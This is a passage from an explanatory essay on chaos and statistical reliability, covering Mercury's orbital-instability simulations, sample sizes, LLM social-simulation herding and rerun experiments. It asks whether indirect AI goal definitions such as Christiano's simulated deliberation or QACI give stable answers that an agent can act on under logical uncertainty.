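| Laskar and Gastineau | Jacobi | 9.1 | 2,501 | 0.9% |
| Abbot's 2021 ensemble | Jacobi | 8.1 | 1,008 | 1.2% |
| Rein and colleagues | Jacobi | 6 | 640 | 0.5% |
| Zeebe | Jacobi | 4 | 1,600 | 0.6% |
| Abbot and colleagues, fixed step | Jacobi | 3.2 | 2,750 | 0.8% |
| Abbot and colleagues, variable step | Jacobi | 3.2 or less | 2,750 | 1.0% |
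| Rein and colleagues, three sets | Heliocentric | 6 to 6.5 | 2,360 | 0% |
| Kaib and Raymond | Heliocentric | 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Rein and colleagues | Heliocentric | 0.6 | 480 | 1.3% |

If the true rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no instability in 2,360 runs is about 1 in 20 billion. The three sets of runs came from two programs that share no integrator code, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain the lack of instabilities. The sets also show that two independent programs can agree on a wrong answer if they use the same method.

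This happens because heliocentric coordinates make Mercury's elliptical orbit turn slightly too fast. Mercury reaches the destabilising resonance with Jupiter when its orbit's rate of turning falls from the current 5.6 or so arcseconds a year to about 4.25. In the heliocentric runs, the artificial turning grows with eccentricity, so when the eccentricity starts to rise, the orbit turns faster, moves away from the resonance and becomes rounder again. At high eccentricity, the artificial turning can be larger than the turning caused by general relativity.

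Rein and colleagues confirmed this by taking a run in which Mercury became unstable and restarting it from 5 million years before Mercury's eccentricity reached 0.7. They ran 100 slightly different copies for each setting. In Jacobi coordinates with six-day steps, Mercury became unstable in every copy. When they doubled the effect of general relativity, it stayed stable in every copy. It also stayed stable in every copy when they used heliocentric coordinates with six-day steps and normal relativity. When they shortened those steps to 0.6 days, Mercury again became unstable in every copy.

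A simple test would not have revealed the problem. Hernandez (2026), in *Artificial precession and instability in solar system and planetary simulations*, derived the artificial turning for a single planet and its star. To a good approximation its average size is

(h²/4) × (m/M)² × ω³ × (1 + e²/4)/(1 − e²)³,

where h is the step, m/M is the planet's mass divided by the star's, and ω is 2π divided by the orbital period. For Mercury and the Sun alone, with six-day steps, this comes to less than a millionth of an arcsecond per century, whereas general relativity contributes 43 arcseconds. The effect becomes large only when there are other planets. Heliocentric coordinates put the Sun's own motion into a separate part of each step, and that motion depends on the momentum of every planet. Hernandez reproduced the strong effect qualitatively with only two planets.

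The artificial turning explains the result of Zeebe's second experiment, which began at an eccentricity where the turning was already strong. It does not explain his first comparison, which went the other way, but the numbers there were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Kaib and Raymond used the same program for their control runs and their runs with passing stars, so the runs with passing stars may also be missing some losses of Mercury.

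The real chaotic wandering of the orbits is much larger than small errors that push in all directions, so it hides them. An error that always pushes the same way when the outcome is decided still biases the results. Running more simulations with that error would only have made the wrong rate look more certain.

### How many runs does a 1% event need?

Even a perfect integrator gives an uncertain rate if there are too few runs. When an outcome has probability p, the typical sampling error of the rate from n independent runs is

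√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an event with a 1% probability, the sampling error is 0.31 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 0.20 points with 2,500. If 10 of 1,000 runs are unstable, the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. If 25 of 2,500 are unstable, the range is about 0.65% to 1.5%. Chance could therefore produce most differences like those among the Jacobi ensembles.

Comparing two integrators takes far more runs than estimating one rate. An 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2,300 runs per integrator. Distinguishing 1% from 1.2% requires about 43,000. The published ensembles therefore show that time steps, integrators and small physical effects don't change Mercury's odds by a large factor, but they could not detect a change of a fifth.

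This matters if a goal's readout depends on a probability. Suppose the utility is 1 if Mercury's chance of becoming unstable exceeds 1%, and 0 otherwise. The 9,601 pooled runs give a chance of about 0.85%, with a sampling error of about 0.1 percentage points. The utility is therefore probably 0, but the true chance could still be slightly above 1%.

### What 16 runs can show

Hippke had to decide how to check a new method when trajectories cannot agree. His program divides a simulation into slices of about 1,000 years and works on many of them at once, using a cheap approximation to guess where each slice starts and then correcting the guesses. It completes 5 billion years in 52 minutes on 64 processor cores. The corrections stop when the planets' positions change by less than about 300 kilometres, and chaos magnifies what is left. Rounding has the same effect on ordinary runs, so Hippke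 does not require the new method to reproduce an ordinary run's trajectory. He sets four other criteria:

1. The energy must not drift steadily in one direction.
2. Errors in energy and angular momentum must be no larger than in an ordinary run.
3. The rates at which the orbits turn and tilt must be correct to within the error that the ordinary time step already causes.
4. The long-term statistics must stay the same, especially how often Mercury's orbit becomes very eccentric.

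For the fourth criterion, he compared 16 parallel runs with 16 ordinary ones over a billion years. Mercury's highest eccentricity averaged 0.316 in the parallel runs and 0.324 in the ordinary ones, and a standard test showed no significant difference in that eccentricity or in eight orbital frequencies. But with groups of 16, the test detects a difference only if the two cumulative distributions are about 50 percentage points apart at some value, so it could not detect a change confined to the most eccentric 1% of runs.

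The comparison provides almost no evidence about instability itself. Even 16 runs of 5 billion years would have an 85% chance of all staying stable if each had a 1% risk of instability. Hippke's runs lasted only a billion years, for which the pooled data give a risk of about 0.01%, so the chance of seeing an instability in either group was a fraction of a percent. If the new method had made instabilities ten times as likely, all 16 parallel runs would still probably have stayed stable. Hippke acknowledges that measuring a 1% probability directly takes at least 1,000 runs.

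The heliocentric error shows why this gap matters. The error is small while Mercury's orbit is fairly round, so a program with this error could probably meet the first three criteria and also pass a comparison of 16 runs over a billion years. The design of Hippke's method is better evidence for it. The method uses Jacobi coordinates, and its corrections would reproduce the ordinary run exactly if they continued to the end.

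A large enough test is now feasible. Hippke's program takes 5.8 hours on a single core to complete an ordinary 5-billion-year run. Two sets of 43,000 runs would take about 500,000 core-hours, compared with the 7 million processor-hours that Laskar and Gastineau's project used.

### Larger effects need fewer runs

*Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (Batygin, Fuller and Adams, 2026) studies a much more common kind of instability. The Sun will lose nearly half its mass as it dies. If it loses the mass smoothly, the giant planets' orbits expand and stay stable. But the Sun may throw the gas off in lumps, and each lump would make it recoil in a random direction and slightly disturb every orbit. Batygin and colleagues ran 48 simulations for each combination of seven lump sizes and two versions of the Sun's final stages, 672 in all. With the smallest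 lumps, at most about 2% of the systems became unstable within 3 billion years after the Sun became a white dwarf. With lumps of a ten-thousandth of the Sun's mass, 83% became unstable in that time in one version and 96% in the other.

To check the time step, they reran 12 of the systems with steps of one year instead of two, and 11 had the same outcome, stable or unstable. One change in 12 is compatible with the step affecting anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40% of outcomes. But changes in opposite directions can cancel in the total, and neither these changes nor sampling error could plausibly turn 2% into 96%. For this result, 48 runs per setting are enough, and the size of the lumps is a much greater source of uncertainty than the time step.

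Batygin and colleagues also found a probable error in an earlier study, which had reported that smooth mass loss would lock Jupiter and Saturn into a resonance. They could not reproduce this in eight attempts. The earlier program had stopped and restarted when the mass loss ended. When Batygin and colleagues rebuilt a simulation at that point and mixed positions relative to the Sun with positions relative to the centre of mass, the ratio of the two planets' periods always shifted towards the resonance, and some of the rebuilt systems were then captured. As with Mercury, a coordinate error seems to have biased the results.

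### Three bodies and star clusters

Astronomers have mostly compared approximate simulations of the planets with one another, but for three bodies they can compare approximate simulations with accurate ones. In *On the reliability of N-body simulations* (2015), Boekholt and Portegies Zwart simulated groups of three stars until one escaped and left the other two as a pair. They ran each starting state with an ordinary double-precision program and with a program called Brutus. Like Liao's procedure for the Lorenz system, Brutus adds digits and reduces the other errors until the result stops changing.

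At least half of the ordinary runs diverged entirely from the accurate trajectory. Their errors were equally likely in either direction, so the ensemble still gave the right distribution of outcomes, provided that the steps were short enough and the researchers discarded runs whose energy had changed by more than 10%. In the runs that stayed near the accurate trajectory, any systematic error in the integrator's energy carried over into the properties of the final pair. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* later followed three-body systems for much longer. According to Rein and colleagues' summary, numerical chaos increased the mixing between regular and chaotic regions and made individual runs less reliable, but the ensemble's statistics still held.

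Nobody has tested large star clusters in the same way. *Statistics of Small-N Simulations*, from the 1990s, calls the belief that simulations of them give valid statistics "an article of faith among practitioners". It cites shadowing as some support, but the shadows that Hayes found for stars under ordinary gravity were short. It also recommends averaging many simulations, since only the statistical results can be right. Averaging reduces the sampling error, but it would not remove a bias like the one in the three-body pairs, because every run would share it and the runs would still agree with one another.

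## Would a simulated person or society reach the same conclusion on every run?

The early reader who worried about the first decisions of Christiano's simulated person thought the whole process could be chaotic, especially if those decisions were hard to reverse. Another reader imagined someone who grew resentful after years of confinement and gave the wrong answer out of spite. A defender of the proposal thought pleasant surroundings would prevent this, but conceded values might change in other ways. For example, people who realised they were hypothetical might change their minds about whether hypothetical people matter.

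An exactly specified program gives the same output every time, so the objection applies to programs that are almost identical, such as two that start from brain scans taken a second apart. The two simulated people would soon have different conversations. They might still reach the same conclusion, because people, unlike planets, sometimes notice their mistakes and go back to correct them.

### Basins of attraction

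A simple equation shows how a system can forget small differences in its starting state:

dx/dt = x − x³.

Any positive starting value moves towards 1, and any negative one moves towards −1. A basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to the same attractor, so here the positive numbers form one basin and the negative numbers form the other. The gap between trajectories from 0.2 and 0.3 disappears as both approach 1, but trajectories from 0.001 and −0.001 end up at opposite attractors. An error of 0.001 in the starting value can change the destination only if the start is within 0.001 of zero, as one in a thousand starting values between −1 and 1 are. In the logistic map, the same error would make the 1,000th value unpredictable from almost any start.

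Motion within a basin can also stay chaotic forever. Two simulated communities might settle on the same moral view and keep disagreeing about everything else. If the readout depends only on the moral view, this sensitivity doesn't affect it. Sensitivity is much more serious if a small initial difference determines which moral view a community settles on.

Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot, to argue that the constant upheaval of the past need not continue. But the ball can land in a different slot on each spin, so even if every simulated society eventually settles down, they may not settle on the same values.

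### Reasons to expect agreement

Very different histories can lead to the same result when something keeps pushing them towards it. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce working wings, but flight evolved in animals more than once, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out. Reasoning can work this way too. Two people who add up the same figures in a different order should get the same total, and if they don't, they can look for the mistake.

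Some moral disagreements are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. A community with unlimited computing power could settle many of these factual questions and correct plain errors of reasoning, whatever order it addressed them in.

The community could also guard against accidental changes in its values. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes how an institution run by AI systems or brain emulations might do this. The institution could store the original minds and start a fresh copy for each important decision. It could also brief several copies differently and let them discuss the result, or have many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge independently and take a majority vote.

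Voting is very effective against random errors. If each copy has a 60% chance of reaching a certain verdict and the copies decide independently, a majority of 101 copies reaches it about 98% of the time. With 1,001 copies, the majority fails to reach it less than one time in a billion. But voting also sharpens the boundary between basins. If each of a million copies has a 51% chance of favouring one side, that side is practically certain to win, but if a slightly later scan reduced the chance to 49%, it would be practically certain to lose.

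Going back to the original minds keeps a community close to its starting values, but it doesn't make the values of two communities converge if they started out different. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a very cautious institution could ban any reasoning that might change its values, which would halt progress in philosophy. It also allows that institutions willing to pursue philosophy might all converge from very different starting points if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks.

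### Reasons to expect divergence

*Convergence and Compromise* is more doubtful about agreement. People today have done very little moral reflection, so Forethought argues that their present agreement is weak evidence about where long reflection would lead. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. People agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they would have to decide what to use them for.

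The essay describes reflection as at least partly a random walk through possible views. A random walk can separate two people even without chaos, because its typical distance from the start grows as the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps of equal length, that distance is about a thousand steps. But if a weak pull towards one view also closes 1% of the remaining distance at every step, the typical distance from that view levels off at about seven steps, however long the walk continues. Whether two people end up with similar views therefore depends largely on whether reflection includes such a pull, and on whether it always leads towards the same view.

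Forethought thinks convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, though people might learn the moral facts and still not want to act on them. If there are no such facts, it sees many "free parameters" in ethics that reflection has no obvious way to settle. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, could still disagree about what happiness is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give a strong intuition that conflicts with a simple theory.

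This argument is mostly about different people, whereas Christiano's process starts from one. Two scans of the same brain a second apart would have the same intuitions and find the same arguments persuasive, so they should agree far more often than two strangers would. They are most likely to disagree where the person's existing values don't favour any answer. For instance, a choice among a million unfamiliar kinds of pleasure might depend on which ones the person happened to try first.

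The order of arguments can matter in the same way. Suppose someone will eventually hear both the case for giving animals' suffering equal weight and the case that morality is an agreement among those who can keep promises. The argument they hear first may change the standards by which they judge the second. Endless time ensures that they hear every argument, but their conclusion may still depend on the order.

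Self-modification could then make an early accident permanent. *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives the example of someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting this, which shields the preference from later arguments. The essay also notes that death has always limited how long one set of values can last, and cites Max Planck's view that science advances partly because older generations die off. A simulated community might lose this correction because its members would not have to die.

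The online essay *CEV*, named after coherent extrapolated volition, argues that agreement gets harder as values are extrapolated further. A Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours similarly, but their plans for the whole universe would differ greatly. One reader replied that social life makes people's behaviour converge quickly but their values only slowly. Another expected people to compromise on shared aims, and thought this would become easier over time because cooperation has tended to increase. Christiano's readout depends on large-scale plans, since the community has to judge what an extremely capable agent does with the world.

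### Eight audiences, the same songs

Researchers have rerun short social processes, though nobody can rerun a million years of deliberation. The best-known example is the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others joined one of eight parallel "worlds", where every song started with no downloads and they could also see how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each one.

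The researchers did this twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order, and then with the most popular songs listed first in the worlds that showed download counts. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. For comparison, they split the participants who had chosen independently into two random groups, and repeated the split 1,000 times.

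Songs' shares varied more between the worlds than between the independent groups, and the difference was larger when the popular songs were listed first. The songs people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. So audiences with no systematic differences turned different songs into hits.

Such path dependence can occur without exponential growth of errors. For example, suppose an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and at each step someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls always settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. The first few draws matter so much because each added ball is a large fraction of the total. If the urn starts with 1,000 balls of each colour, early draws matter much less,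 and the final share is usually within about one percentage point of 50%.

People don't only copy earlier choices, though. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a reanalysis of the Music Lab data, which found that songs' popularity moved closer to their independent appeal as more people made choices, so the effects of early accidents had at least partly started to fade.

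The experiment provides little evidence about careful deliberation, because each participant took part only once and could not discuss the songs with anyone. It is also hard to prove someone's taste in music wrong. The experiment's results apply best to questions where a community has no independent way to check an answer and its members look to one another for guidance.

### Rerunning simulated societies

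Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text, in place of people. They tested 13 models and created 16 worlds for each. Agents in every world saw how many recommendations each song had received, and in eight of the worlds the list also put the most recommended songs first. The 720 agents in each world all used the same model but had different assigned backgrounds and musical tastes. They took turns choosing four of 48 newly written songs by title, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend.

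When agents chose independently, two random groups using the same model gave almost identical results. When agents could see earlier recommendations, the worlds diverged. Models without a reasoning mode were, on average, more than twice as unpredictable as the people in Music Lab. Models with a reasoning mode were only slightly more unpredictable than people, and three of them were slightly more predictable than people when the popular songs came first. For 12 of the 13 models in the first set of worlds and all 13 in the second, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. The models' errors were also less likely than people's to correct themselves.

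The comparison with people is rough because the agents read lyrics while people heard music. But a population of agents that share one model somewhat resembles a community of copies of one person. Such copies might agree closely when they think separately, yet reach different conclusions on different runs once they influence one another. More capable models were less susceptible to this, which is mildly encouraging for a simulated community that grows wiser.

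Interaction does not always enlarge differences. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described the same strategic character to the model in two ways. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, changing the description reduced cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%, a drop of 75 percentage points. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the same change shifted cooperation by an average of 27 points. Interaction also amplified the effect in a Claude model and a Gemini model, but slightly reduced it in a DeepSeek model.

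These figures are averages over 30 runs per description, so the rewording changed the statistics and not just individual runs. The rewording was also a much larger change than a one-second delay in a scan. Still, the result suggests that two ways of turning the same brain data into a program could seem equivalent to the engineers but lead to communities that behave differently on almost every run.

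At the other extreme, *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports almost no variation between runs. The researchers simulated how opinions about whether the Earth is flat spread among a billion agents over 100 rounds. They ran the simulation five times, with different random choices of which influential agents were active in each round. The shares that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral never varied between runs by more than 0.006% of their average.

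Much of this stability probably comes from the number of agents. If a billion agents each made an independent random choice, the totals would typically vary by a few thousandths of a percent. The researchers also replaced the language model with a simpler network that imitates it, to isolate the effect of those random choices. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), by contrast, argues that when a society's members converse freely, small fluctuations in conversation can cause sudden shifts across the whole network, so that different runs do not follow the same large-scale path. Both could be right, because an average over a billion opinions can be stable even when one committee's decision is not. Christiano's number and a reply in QACI are more like the committee's decision, particularly if a few people write them.

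### Twelve populations of bacteria

The longest repeated history of this kind began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical flasks. Each day, his team moved 1% of each population to fresh liquid, where the bacteria doubled between six and seven times before the sugar ran out. The team also froze samples at regular intervals so that they could restart any population from an earlier point.

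The twelve populations evolved similarly in many ways. After 20,000 generations, they grew roughly 70% faster than their ancestor on average, and all had larger cells. But the liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population, but none of the other eleven, had evolved the ability to use it, and that population became much larger.

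Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then restarted that population from its frozen samples and reported the results in 2008. The ability evolved again in some of the reruns, but only those started from later generations. One or more mutations had apparently made the ability possible long before it appeared. In terms of basins, the population had probably moved to a state from which it could reach a new outcome while it still looked much like the other populations.

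Bacteria do not deliberate, and natural selection gave all twelve populations the same standard of success, which a moral community may not have. Still, the populations evolved in similar ways for about fifteen years before one took a different course. A simulated community could likewise seem settled for thousands of years before it came across an idea that changed its conclusion.

Twelve runs are also too few to rule out rare outcomes. If all twelve had had the same outcome, the chance of a different one on the next run could have been as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. With eight runs, as in Music Lab, the upper limit would be 31%.

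Christiano's simulated person could do far better by using the unlimited computer to repeat the deliberation billions of times. Copies of the person could start separately, hear the arguments in different orders and compare conclusions only at the end. If nearly all of them agreed, a scan taken a second later would probably have led to the same answer. If they split into several camps, the person would have to choose between them or find a compromise, and that choice could also depend on the exact second when the scan was taken.

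## Can an agent pursue a goal whose output it cannot compute?

If the technicians settle on one scan, Christiano's definition has exactly one output, a fixed number. An agent that pursues this output still can't compute it, because no physical machine could run the community's deliberation to its end. The agent has to act on guesses about what the number is.

### Uncertainty about a fixed answer

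People often have to guess at fixed answers. Someone without a calculator may be unsure whether 8,633 is prime, although there is nothing random about the answer (it isn't prime, because 89 × 97 = 8,633). This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what a definite computation returns. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) describes it as uncertainty about "logical sentences whose truth-values have not been calculated".

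Standard probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about what a program outputs. As *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains, coherent probabilities give every theorem a probability of 1. If a program outputs 7, then "this program outputs 7" is a theorem, so a coherent reasoner would be certain of it without running the program. A reasoner could approximate coherent probabilities in stages, but its approximation might become reasonable only after it had run the program, "which defeats the purpose".

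*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns usable probabilities earlier. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain it as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow process of deduction keeps proving more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

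Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing one kind of sentence at 70 cents, although only half of these sentences turn out to be true. A trader who sells a share of each gains an average of 20 cents per share and can keep doing this forever. A logical inductor must therefore eventually correct such prices, even for sentences it has no time to check individually.

The Benford test requires the same ability. About 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1, so someone who can't work out the first digit of an enormous power of 3 should assign a probability of about 30.1% to that digit being 1. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* gives an algorithm for the general case. If the truth values in a simple sequence of sentences look like the tosses of a biased coin, the algorithm's probabilities for those sentences converge to the coin's bias.

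Chaotic simulations produce many sentences of this kind. Suppose the logistic map again starts from 0.3, but the utility depends on whether the 10¹⁰⁰th iterate, rather than the 1,000th, exceeds 1/2. Nobody could calculate the binary digits that decide this. If they behave like random digits, an agent should give each answer a probability of 1/2. Similarly, an exactly specified Solar System has only one future, but an agent can use the ensemble estimate of 99% as its probability that Mercury survives in that future.

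These long-run guarantees don't establish how soon the probabilities become good, or whether they will be good for the one computation that defines an agent's goal.

### Kosoy's objection and Christiano's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, discussed this problem with Christiano in an online exchange about how an AI could learn human values. Kosoy thought that predicting the result of a very long human deliberation was "definitely worth exploring" as a way to set a goal. But exact prediction might be infeasible, and it is hard to define what counts as a valid approximation without first specifying the goal in some other way.

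Suppose the deliberation produces a thousand-page description of a good world, and the AI predicts all of it correctly except for one missing "not". The prediction is wrong by only one word, but it could lead to a disaster. To judge which errors are small, we would need to know what matters, which is what the deliberation was supposed to determine.

Christiano replied that he also assumed exact prediction was infeasible. His agent would not choose one approximate prediction and act as if it were true. It would maximise the expected value of U(a), the score that the deliberation would give to action a, "given its uncertainty about U". For example, suppose the agent thinks the community might reach one of three moral views:

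| Action | View A (50%) | View B (30%) | View C (20%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devote everything to A's ideal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Devote everything to B's ideal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Protect people and keep options open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Torture people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent protects people and keeps options open, although no view ranks that first. It also avoids torture without knowing which view is right. The goal is still the single output of the simulation, and the percentages describe only the agent's ignorance. (Redefining the goal as an average over many runs would be a different proposal.)

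The scores here apply to actions, whereas a utility function usually scores the states of the world that actions lead to. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* leaves open whether maximising the score of actions is a satisfactory alternative to maximising the utility of states.

Christiano's reply removes the need to define a good approximation, but the agent still needs a way to produce its percentages. Kosoy doubted that it would have one. She worked with optimal predictors, which are efficient algorithms whose estimates no other efficient algorithm can significantly improve. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) develops this framework. Every function has an optimal predictor, but in general the predictor needs stored information that is as hard to compute as the function itself.

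The exceptions include problems for which we can generate examples with known answers. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply two primes to get a practice problem with a known answer. Nobody can generate such examples for a million-year deliberation. Kosoy also saw no structure in Christiano's simulation that would let a predictor avoid the enormous amount of computation needed to run it. She suspected that no feasible agent could pursue such a goal.

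Christiano pointed to humans as a counterexample, since people can pursue abstract goals they can't evaluate. Kosoy answered that people do this only for special goals. Our mathematical intuitions, for instance, come from statements with short proofs, and she expected those intuitions to do very poorly on arbitrary statements.

Christiano then conceded that an optimal predictor was almost certainly unavailable and that no known technique could build an agent with such a goal. But he thought a person could try to maximise the output of a long process of reflection "to the best of their abilities", and that this would be good enough. In his view, the agent needs to be close to optimal only at shorter-term tasks such as gathering resources, where it can learn from results.

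They disagreed mainly about how far an agent can generalise from questions it can check to one it can't. An agent could practise on deliberations that last a day or a year and extend the pattern to a million years. This would work well if long deliberations mostly continue what short ones begin, but badly if they change course late, as one of Lenski's populations of bacteria did after 31,500 generations. Christiano himself said that long-run guarantees "have no teeth" unless an AI can train on cases as complex as the real one.

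### No shortcut that always works

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that no method lets an agent be certain of the output of every program without doing all the work. It considers a system that is asked whether a program halts within T steps, may answer "don't know", and is never wrong. For any such system and any T, some program has a short proof that it doesn't halt within T steps, yet the system answers "don't know" unless the system itself runs for nearly T steps.

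Proofs of this kind usually rely on a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. Most simulations contain no such program, but Christiano's definition comes closer than most because the community is supposed to simulate the agent and judge what it does. To predict the output exactly, the agent might have to predict a process that contains a copy of itself making the same prediction. This obstacle does not depend on chaos, and it does not prevent the agent from assigning probabilities to possible outputs.

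### Can anyone simulate the universe from its beginning?

QACI refers to the history of a whole universe, so it raises the problem of computing power in its most extreme form. One critic argued online that no being, however intelligent, could simulate the universe from its beginning while living inside it. The simulator would have to fit inside the thing it simulates, and because of chaos, intelligence could not make up for missing details. The critic accepted that intelligence helps with systems that are not chaotic, and that living things to some extent keep errors from building up. But a plan that had to start from the first moment would be of little use to any finite AI.

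Leake gave two answers. The first was that there might be enough computing power. The part of the universe that could have influenced us is much smaller than the part we could influence in the future, so a quantum computer built in the larger part might have room to simulate the smaller one. The past is one computation, however chaotic it was, and running it in full would give every decimal place. Leake compared this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A machine made of these cells could replay its own past exactly if it had enough empty grid to build on. Leake acknowledged that the comparison might fail because of quantum mechanics, and that finding the right starting state might take exponential time.

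Leake's second answer was that the AI doesn't need to run the simulation. You don't know what your neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday, but you can guess. If he is French, he was probably thinking about something French rather than something Korean, and about his own family rather than yours. Similarly, an AI could assign probabilities to the simulation's possible outputs, keep refining them, and maximise expected utility over the goals those outputs imply. This is essentially Christiano's reply to Kosoy.

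The second answer persuaded the critic that plans like QACI do not fail in the way the original argument claimed, but the critic still rejected the first answer. The critic's example was the air temperature 500 feet above a point on the ocean at the moment the apple touched Newton's head. The critic argued that no computer would ever recover this temperature to ten or fifteen decimal places, and doubted that one could recover it even to five. In the critic's view, the universe would never have room for the full computation, and any workable method would have to simplify.

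Another participant worried that nobody can measure the universe's starting conditions even approximately. The critic answered that an AI could infer them by working backwards from the present. The participant found this approach much less troubling because it starts from something we have information about.

The Game of Life is easier to replay exactly because its cells are either on or off, so there is no rounding. If the laws of a simulated universe use continuous quantities, longer runs need more digits of precision. QACI's formula also covers every possible starting tape, so an exact evaluation would have to run a vast number of universes.

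The second answer is stronger because QACI's score depends on what certain people would write if they found a different message on their computer, and not directly on the temperature in Newton's day. An AI can study those people, or records of them, without reconstructing the previous fourteen billion years. Chaos would make the weather during the week of their reply unpredictable, but a colleague could still guess roughly what they would write. The guess gets harder the longer they deliberate.

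*The formal goal is a pointer* gives a similar answer to the objection that QACI isn't computable. A goal only has to point to human values, just as "the contents of this box" refers to something definite before anyone opens the box. A capable AI would recognise that the process leads to human values and work those out by an easier route. This assumes that the process leads to them on nearly every run. If small accidents decide which of several moral views the simulated people reach, an AI that knew a great deal about human values could only narrow the answer down to those views.

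### A goal behind a hash

Christiano argued in 2012 that an agent could have well-founded beliefs about its utility function U without being able to calculate it. If people can work out that U would probably count torture as bad, an agent that reasons as well as people do can too.

One commenter tested this argument with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from a file. The only practical way to recover the file from its hash is to try one candidate after another. The commenter replaced the brain scan in the definition of U with its hash, which is long enough that no two files are likely to share it. The definition then calls for a brute-force search to recover the scan, and continues as before. U is still the same function, and we still expect it to count torture as bad because we know where the hash came from. An agent that has only the definition can't tell whether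 it does, since finding even a hidden file of just 256 random bits might take 10⁷⁷ tries.

Christiano's 2012 essay had already suggested that an agent unable to work this out for itself could reason as people do, or ask them, as long as it recognised that people are good at predicting one another. The commenter objected that the agent would first need a usable model of a human, which might take more computing power than it has at the start. It was also unclear what the agent should ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

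People often learn about mathematics from the physical world. Someone who reads a product off a calculator relies on a link between the display and the multiplication. Similarly, an agent that found the laboratory's records could learn that the hash came from a scan of a particular person, and then interview that person. The example therefore doesn't prove that the agent can never learn its goal. But an exact definition may give no guidance by itself, in which case any guidance has to come from other evidence. Christiano's later definition tries to avoid depending on links between physical evidence and mathematics, because people can't check the mathematics directly.

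### When does chaos resemble a hash?

With a good hash function, changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of the hash, and no feature of the file is visible in the result. A chaotic system scrambles fine details in a similar way, but it often leaves coarse features unchanged.

The logistic map can show both kinds of behaviour. Suppose a goal rewards action A if the 10¹⁰⁰th iterate exceeds 1/2, and action B otherwise. Each action has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, just as if a hash determined which action was rewarded. If the threshold is lowered to 0.01, action A has an expected utility of 0.94 and action B has 0.06, because typical trajectories of the map spend about 94% of their time above 0.01. The trajectory is no easier to predict than before, since only the threshold has changed.

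The agent's uncertainty matters only if it affects how the agent ranks its actions. If chaos changes every action's score by the same unknown amount, the ranking stays the same. If chaos adds a different unpredictable amount to each action's score, but these amounts have the same expected value, the agent should still choose the action that looks best without them. The goal gives the agent no guidance only when every action has the same expected score.

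More information about the starting state doesn't necessarily help. Once a chaotic system has mixed, the probabilities no longer depend on where it started, so measuring the start a thousand times more accurately wouldn't change them. Information about features that change slowly can still help. For example, the shape of Mercury's orbit today is evidence about whether Mercury will survive.

In a simulated society, the detailed conversations will probably resemble the hash, and a widely shared aversion to torture Mercury's orbit. The community's choice among unfamiliar kinds of pleasure could resemble either. In the exchange with Kosoy, Christiano gave another example, in which someone objects to texts that contain secret messages, but the messages are hidden so well that the texts look random. Nobody can score a finished text, but an agent can avoid ways of writing that predictably put secret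 messages into texts. An agent may therefore be able to judge a method even when it can't judge the result.

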